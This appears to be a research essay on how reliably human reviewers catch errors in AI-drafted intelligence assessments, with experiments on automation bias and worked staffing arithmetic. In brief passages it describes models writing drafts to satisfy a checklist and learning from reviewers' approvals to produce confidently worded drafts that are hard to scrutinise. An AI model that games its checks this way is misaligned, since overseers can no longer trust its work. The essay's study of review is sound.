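To verify a trend, a reviewer has to find out whether the activity itself changed or only the amount of intelligence collected on it. Suppose an AI assistant flags that reports of missile boats near a port have doubled from 20 a month to 40. If satellites also passed over the port twice as often, the number of sightings per pass has not changed. Without the satellite schedule, the assistant can report the increase correctly and still mislead the reviewer.

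### When the same system drafts and checks

Under Ellis's plan, an assistant could write a key judgment and then check it against the standards, so the same error could affect both steps. Suppose the model wrongly treats a northern port as frozen until May. It would draft a judgment that boats cannot arrive before then, and miss the error when it checks the draft.

Suppose a draft contains ten errors and the checker normally catches 80 per cent, so an analyst expects two to remain. If six of the ten come from gaps that the drafter and the checker share, the checker may miss all six and catch about three of the other four. About seven errors would then remain, and the analyst may stop looking after she finds two.

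A test with planted errors could overstate how well the model catches its own mistakes. People who plant errors tend to change a date or a name in a correct document, and the model may be good at detecting such changes, but it is less likely to detect errors it made itself.

The documents can cause the same trouble. ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* gives the example of an analyst who pastes part of a report into an AI system and asks for a synthesis. Her reviewer does not know what she left out, and a checker that receives only the same extract cannot identify it either, even if it is a different model. Suitor works for a company that sells AI to intelligence agencies, so he has an interest in the problem, but his example is realistic.

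A model can also write its draft to fit the checklist. If the checklist requires a draft to consider alternatives, the model will include a paragraph of them, and a checker looking for that paragraph will find it. The reviewer still has to judge whether the alternatives are serious. Separate checking tools, discussed in a later section, can reduce some of these problems.

Ellis also wants the CIA to use several suppliers. He said the agency could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI. His remark followed a dispute in which Anthropic, an AI company, tried to restrict the use of its model for lethal attacks and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Having several suppliers would make it easier to check one company's model against another's. But each change of model makes some of a reviewer's experience obsolete. If she has learned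 over a year that one model tends to overstate likelihood, she may wrongly expect the same of its replacement. The agency would also have to measure her detection rate again.

### Analysts as arbiters

The CIA publishes a journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, in which current and former officers, among others, debate such changes. They do not write on the agency's behalf. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024) urged caution about how fast and how thoroughly agencies should adopt language models, but allowed that the models might take over routine updates and summaries with humans in the loop.

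By December 2025 the journal had published a much more ambitious plan. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) describes three phases in which AI goes from tool to collaborator to strategic partner. In the first phase, officers oversee AI systems and verify their outputs instead of collecting and processing data by hand. All three have worked on digital strategy at the CIA, and Rachel Grunspan once directed the office responsible for it.

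They expect officers to need better judgment as well as technical skills, but do not explain how an officer would verify an output or how long that should take. Some of their proposals would make verification harder. In the second phase, AI would "synthesize new data to fill gaps". If clouds hid the northern port for two days and a model filled in where the boats probably were, a reviewer would need to see which positions came from photographs. The proposals would also let teams of people and AI act without referring decisions to their superiors. That would save time, but a manager or another agency often notices what the team has missed.

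In the June 2026 issue, a professor at the National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence staff, was more worried. Earlier technology gave analysts more data and faster ways to sort it, she argued, but people still did the reasoning. A language model suggests hypotheses, summarises evidence and builds an argument, so it helps form the judgment. Analysts who used to interpret the evidence themselves now judge between interpretations that a machine offers, and when short of time they may simply accept them.

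The professor pointed out that this influence starts before the draft. If an analyst asks a model whether the navy will base missile boats at the port, she will probably get reasons for and against. If she asks what the longer pier is for, the answer may include the ferry. A reviewer who sees only the final text cannot tell which question she asked. The model can shape the work again at each later stage, as the analyst returns to it to refine her ideas.

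The professor overstated part of her case. She claimed that AI cannot think, and noted that a language model, when asked, will answer that it cannot generate new knowledge. But a model's description of itself depends on its training and is poor evidence of what it can do. Her main argument does not depend on the claim that AI cannot think, because an analyst can rely too heavily even on an able colleague, and a more capable model would be easier to rely on.

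She recommended that agencies mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts behind them. She also urged them to protect practices that force disagreement, such as appointing a devil's advocate, and to combine several models with human judgment so that analysts do not all converge on one answer. Finally, she recommended training analysts in the weaknesses of AI, keeping audit logs, adding validation steps, and reviewing cases in which a judgment derived from AI turned out to be wrong.

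The first recommendation goes further than the notice ODNI already requires, because a reviewer could see which sentences to distrust. But it is hard to carry out when an analyst and a model have rewritten a paragraph six times between them. It would be more practical to follow Suitor's suggestion and record what the AI proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected. A manager who saw that an analyst had accepted 98 of 100 suggestions, most within seconds, would have good reason to look at her drafts.

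The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* makes a related case for an auditable log of the whole analysis. Reports usually leave out the alternatives an analyst considered and her doubts about sources, and AI could make these easy to record. The log would help reviewers check for omissions, since they could see that the analyst had considered the ferry and why she dropped it, but it would also give them more to read.

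None of the five recommendations would establish how many errors reviewers catch. Studying past failures covers only the errors that someone eventually noticed. An agency could use the audit logs and validation steps to help measure the catch rate if it also had someone recheck a sample of approved drafts.

### Analysis as delegation

In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst who writes under the pen name William Martin starts from the idea that intelligence is a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's meetings or inspect its missiles, so they delegate both observation and "sense-making" to an intelligence service.

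Even before AI, presidents delegated analysis to people whose work they could not repeat themselves. AI adds a further delegation, from the analyst to the machine, which lacks some of the same safeguards. The president can ask the analyst how she knows that the boats are coming, and her career may suffer if she bluffs. She can ask the model the same question, but McAuliffe argued at the Virginia conference that no AI can yet explain its reasoning well enough to justify such confidence.

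Computer scientists who study AI agents also treat delegation as more than handing over a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, includes in delegation the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, along with clear roles. An intelligence agency can give a model the task and some of the authority, but under ODNI's rules staff keep the responsibility, so the analyst has to answer for reasoning she did not do.

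Policymakers could also bypass the agency. Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told the same conference that officials frustrated by secretive sources and methods may turn to their own language models for advice. A commercial chatbot lacks reports from spies and classified satellite pictures, but it can interpret the news for an official in seconds. Her warning supports the view in *Software-Defined Intelligence* by Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, that the agencies could become obsolete before they notice. If an agency refuses AI to protect the quality of its analysis, its readers may switch to analysis that nobody has reviewed.

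### How junior analysts learn

The professor's most practical worry was about new analysts, who learn much of their job by arguing over drafts with more experienced colleagues. Suppose a new analyst writes 40 drafts in her first year and her manager makes 15 corrections to each, for a total of 600. Many of those corrections come with a conversation about why the evidence does not support the claim. If an AI assistant fixes two-thirds of the problems before the manager sees them, the analyst gets only 200 corrections, and she may learn less even though her reports improve.

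SCSP's summary of Ellis's plans suggests the opposite, that AI would free officers for critical thinking and mentorship by taking over routine sifting. An assistant could also teach the new analyst if it gave a reason for each correction and she tried to answer it before accepting the change. Neither Ellis nor the professor offered data on what happens in practice.

Much depends on whether managers spend the hours they save with junior staff or use them to issue more reports. Ellis wants AI to increase the scale of the work, so the hours are more likely to go to reports unless someone protects the time for training.

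The CIA might not notice a loss of skill among its analysts for years, because the people who would review the first AI drafts learned to write assessments without such help and can often sense when an argument is weak. An analyst who joins in 2028 might be reviewing other people's work by the mid-2030s without ever having made a difficult judgment from raw reports. The CIA could guard against this by having new analysts write some assessments unaided and comparing their ability to find errors with that of earlier recruits. This would reduce output somewhat now, but the plan for officers to run teams of AI agents depends on officers who can tell when an agent is wrong.

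### Ratcliffe's case for speed

On 30 June 2026 Ratcliffe defended rapid adoption of AI in a speech at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington. "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech," he said, according to DiMolfetta's *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026). He added that no such approach exists and that the agency had to be aggressive. His audience included companies that sell technology to the government, and the CIA's published text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), credits them with a key role in solving some of the country's most daunting technological problems.

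Ellis is right that waiting has drawbacks. Analysts without AI leave relevant reports unread, and if the February retractions were justified, ordinary review let faulty assessments stand for years. He also points to China, which he says was nowhere near the United States in technological innovation five to ten years ago and has since caught up a great deal.

But the critics in the CIA's journal are not asking for a risk-free approach. The professor wants records, training, dissent and audits, and the agency can have all of these while it adopts AI. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* argues that tradecraft is now a main constraint on performance, more than the technology is. If so, an agency that invests only in faster models will produce drafts faster than it can review them, and the drafts will either wait or go out with less review.

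Ratcliffe's argument is strongest for tasks where mistakes are easy to reverse. If an assistant sorts cables badly, an engineer can adjust it the same day, provided someone notices. But a wrong key judgment may reach the president before anyone corrects it. Ratcliffe has reason to know this, because a review he commissioned of the 2016 election assessment criticised it as rushed.

At the SCSP summit, retired CIA executive Wayne McCool proposed that analysts experiment widely with AI without exposing policymakers to its unrefined outputs. A team could have an AI assistant draft routine updates for three months, keep them inside the agency, and ask a second analyst to count the errors that the first analyst approved. The CIA could start at once, and Ratcliffe could use the count to judge when he needed to "course correct".

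## Experiments on whether reviewers catch machine errors

Almost no published study has tested the kind of review the CIA plans by having one analyst approve AI drafts and a second count the errors the first missed. In the closest published experiments, cybersecurity specialists tried to tell fake reports from real ones, and members of the public and army cadets identified aircraft with a computer's advice. The specialists, who could not look anything up, caught about a fifth of the fakes. Members of the public often abandoned their own answer for the computer's, and the cadets did so less often. None of these experiments gave reviewers a sourced draft and the chance to open its sources.

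### What studies of open-source intelligence have tested

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* surveys 74 studies and other documents on AI in open-source intelligence, the analysis of public material such as news and social media. It found that human oversight is widely proposed but seldom evaluated. The survey divides the work into nine areas, such as collection, fact-checking and reporting, and found partial evaluations of oversight in three of them and a full one in none.

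Mukhopadhyay and Luther, whose work the survey covers, designed checkpoints at which a person reviews an AI agent's work, but they did not test whether analysts catch the agent's errors there. No study in the survey tested whether people made better decisions with AI-assisted intelligence than without it.

The survey calls for experiments, with at least 30 participants each, on when reviewers catch errors and when they merely approve the AI's output. It also recommends studying how much reviewers must understand about language models, and how their accuracy changes as they move from working alongside the AI to supervising it.

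In the meantime it recommends that analysts review AI output at set points, though it presents this as an inference and not a tested result. The inference is reasonable, because there is good evidence that models make mistakes. But an agency that follows the advice won't know how reliably its reviews catch them.

The survey may have missed some experiments because one person chose and categorized the studies, and the search was in English and did not exhaust several large databases. It would certainly have missed classified experiments, and an intelligence agency may already have answered some of these questions in private.

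### Ten specialists and the fake threat reports

The survey's main evidence about reviewers comes from a 2021 experiment in which ten cybersecurity professionals tried to tell real threat reports from fake ones. Threat reports describe hacking groups, their methods and the software flaws they exploit. The participants had 2 to 30 years of experience, with an average of 15.

To make the fakes, researchers further trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 records of software flaws and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. They gave it the first sentence of a real report and had it write the rest, up to 500 words. Its texts mixed true and false statements. One described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, as Russian.

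Each participant then labelled 28 real reports and 28 fakes. The researchers did not let them use search engines or any other outside source.

| | Labelled real | Labelled fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reports | 206 | 74 | 280 |
| Fake reports | 220 | 60 | 280 |

The participants caught 60 of the 280 fakes, or 21 per cent. Tossing a coin would have caught about half. They accepted 79 per cent of the fakes and 74 per cent of the real reports, but with only ten people that difference is too small to mean much. They also rejected 74 real reports, more than the number of fakes they caught.

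The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the survey's suggestion that expert review is ineffective against deliberately fabricated material. The participants had only the wording and their own knowledge to go on, and could not recognise a fake from those. In a real office, any of them could have looked up APT41 in a minute, as anyone at West Midlands Police could have looked up West Ham's results. The participants had skill but no access to evidence, which are two of the five parts of the test for meaningful oversight.

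Newer models write much better than GPT-2, so a reviewer today is even less likely to notice a false statement by its style. A more useful version of the experiment would have two groups of reviewers, one of which could open the underlying sources for ten minutes per report. The difference between their detection rates would show how much access to the sources helps reviewers catch errors.

### Nine thousand people and an enemy aircraft

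*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, for automation bias. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who assessed Trump's memorandum on AI. The survey took place in 2022, so its results may not hold for people who now use chatbots every day.

Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then played ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. After most answers they received a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers described this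 adviser either as extensively tested or as still in training, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. If every kind of advice was equally common, half of the advice was wrong and about half contradicted the participant's first answer. Participants may therefore have changed their answer in as many as 46 per cent of the cases where the advice contradicted it.

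Participants' willingness to switch varied with their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more background, and 16 per cent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

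If analysts behave the same way, a short course on AI could make a beginner more deferential before further training made her less so. This is only a possibility, because the researchers compared different people and did not train anyone. Few participants had much background in AI, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Switching to the adviser's answer can improve a participant's accuracy. Suppose she is right with probability *p*, the adviser is right with probability *q*, and she switches in a share *s* of their disagreements, regardless of who is right. Switching helps her when she was wrong and the adviser was right, which has probability (1 − *p*) × *q*. It hurts her in the opposite case, which has probability *p* × (1 − *q*). The first probability minus the second is *q* − *p*, so her accuracy changes by *s* × (*q* − *p*).

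In practice rounds the participants were right 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing, so switching to advice that was right half the time would barely lower their accuracy. An expert who was right 90 per cent of the time and switched to the same adviser's answer in 40 per cent of disagreements would fall to 74 per cent. If the adviser were right 95 per cent of the time, switching just as often would raise her accuracy to 92 per cent.

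In both cases the expert contributes little as a reviewer, because she gives way to wrong advice as readily as to right advice. A good reviewer resists wrong advice more often than right advice, but the overall switching rate does not measure whether participants did so.

Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which should protect against anchoring, but they still often switched. Reviewers of AI drafts usually see the machine's answer first, so they may defer more than the participants did.

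### What West Point cadets did differently

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time and the civilians 11.6 per cent. A summary table in the paper gives higher rates, 14 and 23 per cent, but on either measure the cadets switched a little more than half as often as the civilians.

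Kahn and colleagues separated good switches from bad ones by looking at cases where an AI contradicted the participant. They counted following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting right advice as "algorithm aversion". They used only the easier rounds, because the harder ones completely hid a feature that participants needed, so nobody could have verified the advice. They conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated. They think military education and training with AI probably helped, but say they cannot prove it.

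A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap in switching is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds they were right 77 per cent of the time, and the civilians 52 per cent. People who are good at a task have less reason to switch, and the switching rates are raw averages that aren't adjusted for skill. If skill explains most of the gap, an agency would gain more from training reviewers in their subject than from warning them about AI. The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were mostly men, more of them had studied science or engineering, and they took the test three years after the civilians.

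The cadets also responded strongly to how the researchers described the adviser. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when it was said to have "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6 per cent when it was said to be still in training. The description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless regard the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, as it would be in ordinary life, where tested systems are usually more reliable.

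NGA's accreditation of its models could have the same effect on imagery analysts. An analyst who checks a model's output less carefully because the model is accredited will miss more errors if the examiners never tested it on images with snow.

The aircraft task is much more like checking a label on a picture than reviewing a written assessment. Its time limits were also shorter than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer said he spent on each person Lavender marked. Kahn and colleagues, citing other reporting from 2024, think early accounts that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong.

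### Why rarer errors may be harder to catch

About half of what participants judged in these experiments was false. Errors in a working AI system should be much rarer. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* found only one measurement of how often a system built for this work makes fabricated or unsupported claims. The rate was 4 per cent, in a bachelor's thesis that used a private collection of documents. That is far below half, though the rate may well be higher with messier material.

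Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 paper in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The variation itself may have kept people alert, so this is not quite a comparison of a good tool with a bad one. But there are also reasons to expect high accuracy alone to have this effect.

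Suppose a reviewer has learned to distrust vague phrases such as "recent imagery", which appear in half of the paragraphs that contain an invented fact and in 5 per cent of sound ones. If she reviews 1,000 paragraphs and 200 contain an invented fact, she will see a vague phrase in 140 of the 1,000, and 100 of those 140 will be wrong. Checking the sources for those 140 is worthwhile, because she will find an error five times out of seven.

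Now suppose a better model invents a fact in only 10 of the 1,000 paragraphs. About 55 paragraphs have a vague phrase, and 5 of those contain an invented fact, so she has to open 11 sources on average to find one error. With a deadline to meet, she may reasonably stop checking. If she does, her detection rate drops from 50 per cent to zero, even though the phrase is as good a clue as before.

The errors may also change, because developers tend to fix the mistakes that people notice and complain about. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors, of which 80 are broken citations and 20 are missing alternative explanations. A reviewer catches 90 per cent of the broken citations and 20 per cent of the missing alternatives, or 76 errors in all. If the developer then removes nine-tenths of the broken citations, 28 errors remain and she catches about 11 of them. Her detection rate falls from 76 per cent to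 about 40 per cent, although her skill and effort have not changed.

Her reports have still improved, because about 17 errors now get through instead of 24. If a tool makes *e* errors and reviewers catch a share *d* of them, *e* × (1 − *d*) errors remain. A better tool makes the final product worse only if the share caught falls enough to outweigh the improvement, as in the third row of this invented example.

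| Tool and reviewer | Errors per 1,000 claims | Detection rate | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| Slightly better tool, equally careful reviewer | 40 | 60% | 16 |
| Slightly better tool, less careful reviewer | 40 | 40% | 24 |
| Much better tool, careless reviewer | 10 | 20% | 8 |

In the last row the reviewer finds only two errors, but the product is still the best of the four, so large gains in accuracy can make up for inattentive review. Small gains may not, and a manager who cuts review time whenever the model improves could easily end up in the third row. The table also gives all errors equal weight. If the eight that remain include a wrong key judgment and the earlier 20 were mostly wrong dates, the readers are worse off.

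Rare errors are also hard to study. To estimate a detection rate to within about 10 percentage points, a researcher needs roughly 100 errors. If one claim in 100 is wrong, the researcher would have to check about 10,000 claims to find them. This helps explain why experimenters use so many fake errors. Planting errors in real drafts takes less work than finding real ones, though reviewers may behave differently when they expect a test.

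### Habit and lost practice

Most experiments last minutes, whereas an analyst might review AI drafts for years. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that reports no new experiment, argues from other researchers' findings that long use of AI weakens the abilities that review depends on. It starts from what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: operators get less practice as a machine does more, so they are least prepared for the unusual case in which it fails.

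Its most useful evidence for intelligence is about the shortcuts people use to judge AI output. Researchers found that users of generative AI took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers who supervised coding agents assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. An intelligence reviewer could make the same mistake with endnotes, which American rules require. If a model supplies one after every claim, she may trust it before she has opened any of the sources.

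The paper's other findings are less relevant. Early evidence suggests that people who write essays with a language model have less brain connectivity while they do it, but that does not establish whether they would notice an invented phone call. Programmers also describe growing tired of approving one request after another. Their accounts are plausible and match the rubber-stamping that managers fear, but none includes a detection rate.

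The paper also warns of a problem if developers train models on reviewers' approvals. A tired reviewer approves drafts that are confidently worded and easy to skim. The model then learns to write such drafts, which are harder to review critically, and approvals become an even worse guide to accuracy. An agency could reduce this risk by checking approvals against an independent measure before using them for training.

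One objection discussed in the paper is that people will learn how far to trust AI, as they did with search engines. The paper's answer is that someone using a search engine judges a document, whereas someone supervising an agent has to follow a chain of actions as it unfolds. This is a good answer for agents but a weaker one for drafting tools, because a draft doesn't change while the reviewer reads it. Reviewers of drafts may well improve with experience, and an agency could test this by measuring the same people's detection rates after a month and after a year.

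### Comparing AI with an unaided analyst

Analysts make mistakes without AI too, so a low detection rate alone is not a reason to reject an AI tool. They also start from flawed material. The survey of open-source intelligence cites an estimate that about 9 per cent of 1.96 million tweets from professional communities in the field were misinformation.

Reviewers can also err by overruling a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite error. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the crews'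 established practice was to default to the automated settings. Experimenters should therefore count both the correct outputs that reviewers reject and the wrong ones they accept.

Two tests in the survey measured models against human experts or their standards, with mixed results. In CyberMetric, 30 cybersecurity experts averaged 72 per cent on multiple-choice questions, while GPT-4o scored 91 per cent. In CyberThreat-Eval, which followed a real workflow at Microsoft, models sorted 488 articles, researched 55 web addresses and drafted reports. Analysts judged that no model's reports were good enough on complex questions, such as which group was behind an attack. Those models were of GPT-4's generation, and newer ones may already do better, according to the survey.

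A manager deciding whether to introduce AI drafting needs a different comparison, one that shows whether her analysts produce better work with the tool than without it in the same amount of time. She could give two groups the same raw material and the same number of hours. In one group, analysts would write reports and a colleague would review them, as happens now. In the other, analysts would review drafts written by a model. Blind graders would then count invented facts, overlooked evidence, neglected alternatives and badly judged likelihoods.

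Both groups need to spend the same amount of time on a report because the tool's main attraction is speed. If one group spends eight hours and the other spends one, the result mixes the effect of AI with the effect of haste.

Even a fair experiment could leave a difficult choice between fewer errors and more answers. Suppose that in 40 hours the first group produces 5 reports with two serious errors each, and the second group, using AI, produces 20 reports with three each. Readers of the AI-assisted reports would receive 60 serious errors instead of 10, but also answers to 15 more questions. Whether they are better off depends on what they would have done without those answers. They might have waited, guessed or asked a commercial chatbot.

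No study in the survey makes this comparison. The aircraft experiments come close in one respect, because each participant answers first without help and then with it. But the researchers made the advice wrong half the time, so the results cannot show whether a real tool would have helped.

The CIA could make the comparison in an internal trial of AI-drafted updates if analysts wrote half of the updates without AI and the second analyst, who counts the errors, did not know which ones. If the team also kept the unreviewed AI drafts, the second analyst could count how many errors the first analyst had removed and how many the first analyst had introduced.

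## What full review costs: a worked example

An agency that knew how long a careful review takes and what share of errors it catches could work out how many reviewers it needs. This section does that calculation for an imaginary desk that reviews short AI-drafted summaries. According to The Cipher Brief, the CIA already has roughly this kind of software, a platform called OSIRIS that uses language models to summarise open sources. The imaginary desk's numbers are all assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

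### Ten reviewers and 200 summaries

The desk has 10 reviewers, each with 6 working hours a day. AI drafts 200 summaries a day, and a reviewer needs 15 minutes to check one against its sources. Four per cent of the drafts contain a serious error, such as an invented phone call or a dropped "not" that reverses what a source said. Reviewers catch 75 per cent of those errors.

Two formulas describe the desk:

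> review hours = summaries × minutes per summary ÷ 60
>
> errors left = summaries × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The reviews take 50 of the 60 available hours, or 83 per cent. The drafts contain 8 serious errors, and reviewers catch 6 of them. The other 10 hours go to correcting the 6 summaries found to be faulty and chasing sources that will not open. These figures exclude labelling training data and accrediting models.

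### Five times the volume

Suppose the AI now drafts 1,000 summaries a day and makes errors at the same rate. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take 250 hours a day. That requires at least 42 people doing nothing else, or 50 at the earlier load of 83 per cent.

If the desk still has 10 reviewers spending 50 hours on review, each summary gets 3 minutes. In that time a reviewer can confirm that a cited report exists and perhaps find one figure in it. Assume that the detection rate falls to 40 per cent. Reviewers then miss 24 of the 40 serious errors in the drafts.

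| Assumed situation | Reviewers | Minutes each | Serious errors in drafts | Detection | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 summaries, 4% wrong | 10 | 15 | 8 | 75% | 2 |
| 1,000 summaries, 4% wrong | 50 | 15 | 40 | 75% | 10 |
| 1,000 summaries, 4% wrong | 10 | 3 | 40 | 40% | 24 |
| 1,000 summaries, 1% wrong | 10 | 3 | 10 | 40% | 6 |
| 1,000 summaries, 0.33% wrong | 10 | 3 | 3.3 | 40% | 2 |

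The 40 per cent is a guess, and it may be generous. If reviewers had the same chance of finding each remaining error in every minute of review, those who miss 25 per cent of errors in 15 minutes would miss 76 per cent in 3 minutes (0.25^(3/15)), and about 30 errors would get through. The 40 per cent figure assumes that reviewers start with the quick checks that catch the most errors.

The desk could instead review 200 summaries properly and send out the other 800 unread. If it chose the 200 at random, it would catch 6 errors and let through 34. Briefly reviewing all 1,000 is better if it catches more than 15 per cent of the errors. Picking the 200 riskiest summaries might reverse this result. The next section discusses that option along with other sampling methods.

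A more accurate model would also help. If only 1 per cent of drafts had a serious error, 6 errors would get through, still three times as many as at the start. To return to 2, the desk would need an error rate of 2 ÷ (1,000 × 0.6), or about 0.33 per cent, a twelvefold improvement. This assumes reviewers stay as alert when errors become rare, and they may not.

Whether the desk needs a twelvefold improvement depends on who reads the summaries. With the 1 per cent model, 6 in every 1,000 summaries go out with a serious error, compared with 10 in every 1,000 on the original desk. An official who reads 20 summaries a day, however many the desk issues, therefore sees fewer serious errors than before. For her, a model error rate of about 1.7 per cent would match the old standard. The total number of errors matters more if someone acts on every summary, for example by adding an address to a target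 list.

### Waiting for a reviewer

So far the summaries have arrived at an even pace. Real ones would come in bursts, after a missile test or a coup, and a reviewer who is already busy falls behind. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard formula for one reviewer who takes drafts in the order they arrive. If the drafts arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, then on average

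> wait before a review starts = load ÷ (1 − load)

The load is the share of her time spent on reviews, and the formula gives the wait as a multiple of the average review time. At a load of 83 per cent, a draft waits 5 times the average review time, or 75 minutes if the average is 15 minutes. At 95 per cent, it waits 19 times the average, or 4 hours and 45 minutes. She has only 14 per cent more work, but the wait almost quadruples because she has too little spare time to clear one burst of drafts before the next arrives.

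The waits are half as long if every review takes exactly 15 minutes. They are much shorter if all ten reviewers share a single queue and whoever is free takes the next draft. Under otherwise similar assumptions, the average wait is then about 4 minutes at 83 per cent and 25 minutes at 95 per cent. Sharing works only if any reviewer can check any draft. If a desk has one Korean speaker, everything in Korean has to wait for that person, even when other reviewers are free.

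If each summary takes 15 minutes to review, the ten reviewers could finish 240 a day by using all 60 of their combined hours. With 1,000 summaries arriving daily, the backlog would grow by 760 a day. Managers would probably soon shorten the reviews, which would reduce delays but lead to more errors.

Analysts can now get correlations from a machine in seconds but may still wait hours or days for coordination with other agencies, source validation or approval, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The article gives no measurements. One would expect such delays if reviewers were working close to capacity, though some of the delay must come from agencies that disagree about the judgment.

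### A software company that doubled its output

Programmers face a similar problem, and they leave better records. At many companies, a colleague reviews each code change before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one company where this happens. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for each engineer to complete twice as many changes within a year with the help of AI.

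The company reached that point in ten months. By April 2026 engineers were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. People reviewed 68 per cent of changes, down from 89 per cent, and wrote comments on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. AI reviewers made up for much of this decline, checking 84 per cent of changes, up from about 19 per cent.

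These percentages hide an increase in human effort. For every 100 changes in early 2025 there were 310 in April 2026. People had commented on about 39 of the 100 and now commented on about 65 of the 310. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. (A comment is only a rough sign of care, because someone who reads a change closely and finds nothing wrong may leave none.)

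On the imaginary desk, overstretched reviewers let many more errors through. He and colleagues found no sign of this at the company. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people no longer had time to look for, or perhaps human review had never caught much. He and colleagues say their measures can miss defects and code that is harder to maintain, so they claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality.

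This offers an intelligence agency only limited reassurance. A software company learns about many of its mistakes when a program fails a test or a customer complains. An official who reads about an invented phone call may never find out that it was invented, so an agency could issue no more corrections than before while making many more errors. The company was also a favourable case because it set no limit on spending for AI tools and its engineers chose when to start using them.

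### Time saved after checking

Claims about how much time AI saves often count only the time it takes to produce a draft. DefenseScoop's *Too much data, too few analysts*, an article sponsored by a defence contractor, says that some analysts have built AI bots that cut a week's work to a few hours, but it doesn't give the time they spend checking the results. If the week was 40 hours and the bot takes 4, an analyst saves 36 hours minus the time she spends checking and correcting the output. She might keep most of those 36 hours on a sorted list of shipping records and almost none of them on a judgment about the navy's plans.

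The evidence from programming is mixed. He et al. cite experiments in which AI made programmers 21 to 56 per cent faster on isolated tasks, and a field study in which it made experienced open-source developers 19 per cent slower. At the company they studied, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author. This suggests that delays in review offset some of the time saved in writing, although the AI-written changes may also have been harder in ways the researchers could not measure.

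AI can also shorten reviews. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a controlled test with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut the average review time by 23 per cent. The same cut on the imaginary desk would shorten a review to about 11.5 minutes, so 39 people instead of 50 could handle 1,000 summaries. This would help only if the faster reviewers still caught 75 per cent of the errors.

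The analysts who used to write the summaries could be a larger source of reviewers. If each of the original 200 summaries took an hour to write by hand, the office needed 34 writers as well as its 10 reviewers. If AI takes over the drafting and all 34 writers move to review, the office has 264 hours a day for review. Giving 1,000 summaries 15 minutes each would use about 95 per cent of that time. Drafts would wait longer, and some of the writers would dislike the work, but the office could handle five times the volume without hiring anyone.

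The office can move its writers to reviewing only once. If output rose fivefold again, to 5,000 summaries, it would need 250 reviewers and have no writers left to move. If its managers had instead cut the 34 posts to save money when the AI arrived, the 10 remaining reviewers would already have had only 3 minutes for each summary.

### Staff cuts in 2025 and 2026

American intelligence agencies have been losing staff while they adopt AI. In May 2025 the Trump administration planned to cut about 1,200 people from the CIA over several years, according to The Washington Post's *Trump administration plans major downsizing at U.S. spy agencies* (2025). The CIA does not disclose its size, but outsiders believe it had about 22,000 staff. Hundreds of them, and possibly more than 1,000, have since left, according to later Post estimates relayed by the Argentine newspaper La Gaceta in *La CIA pierde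 agentes y temen por sus secretos*.

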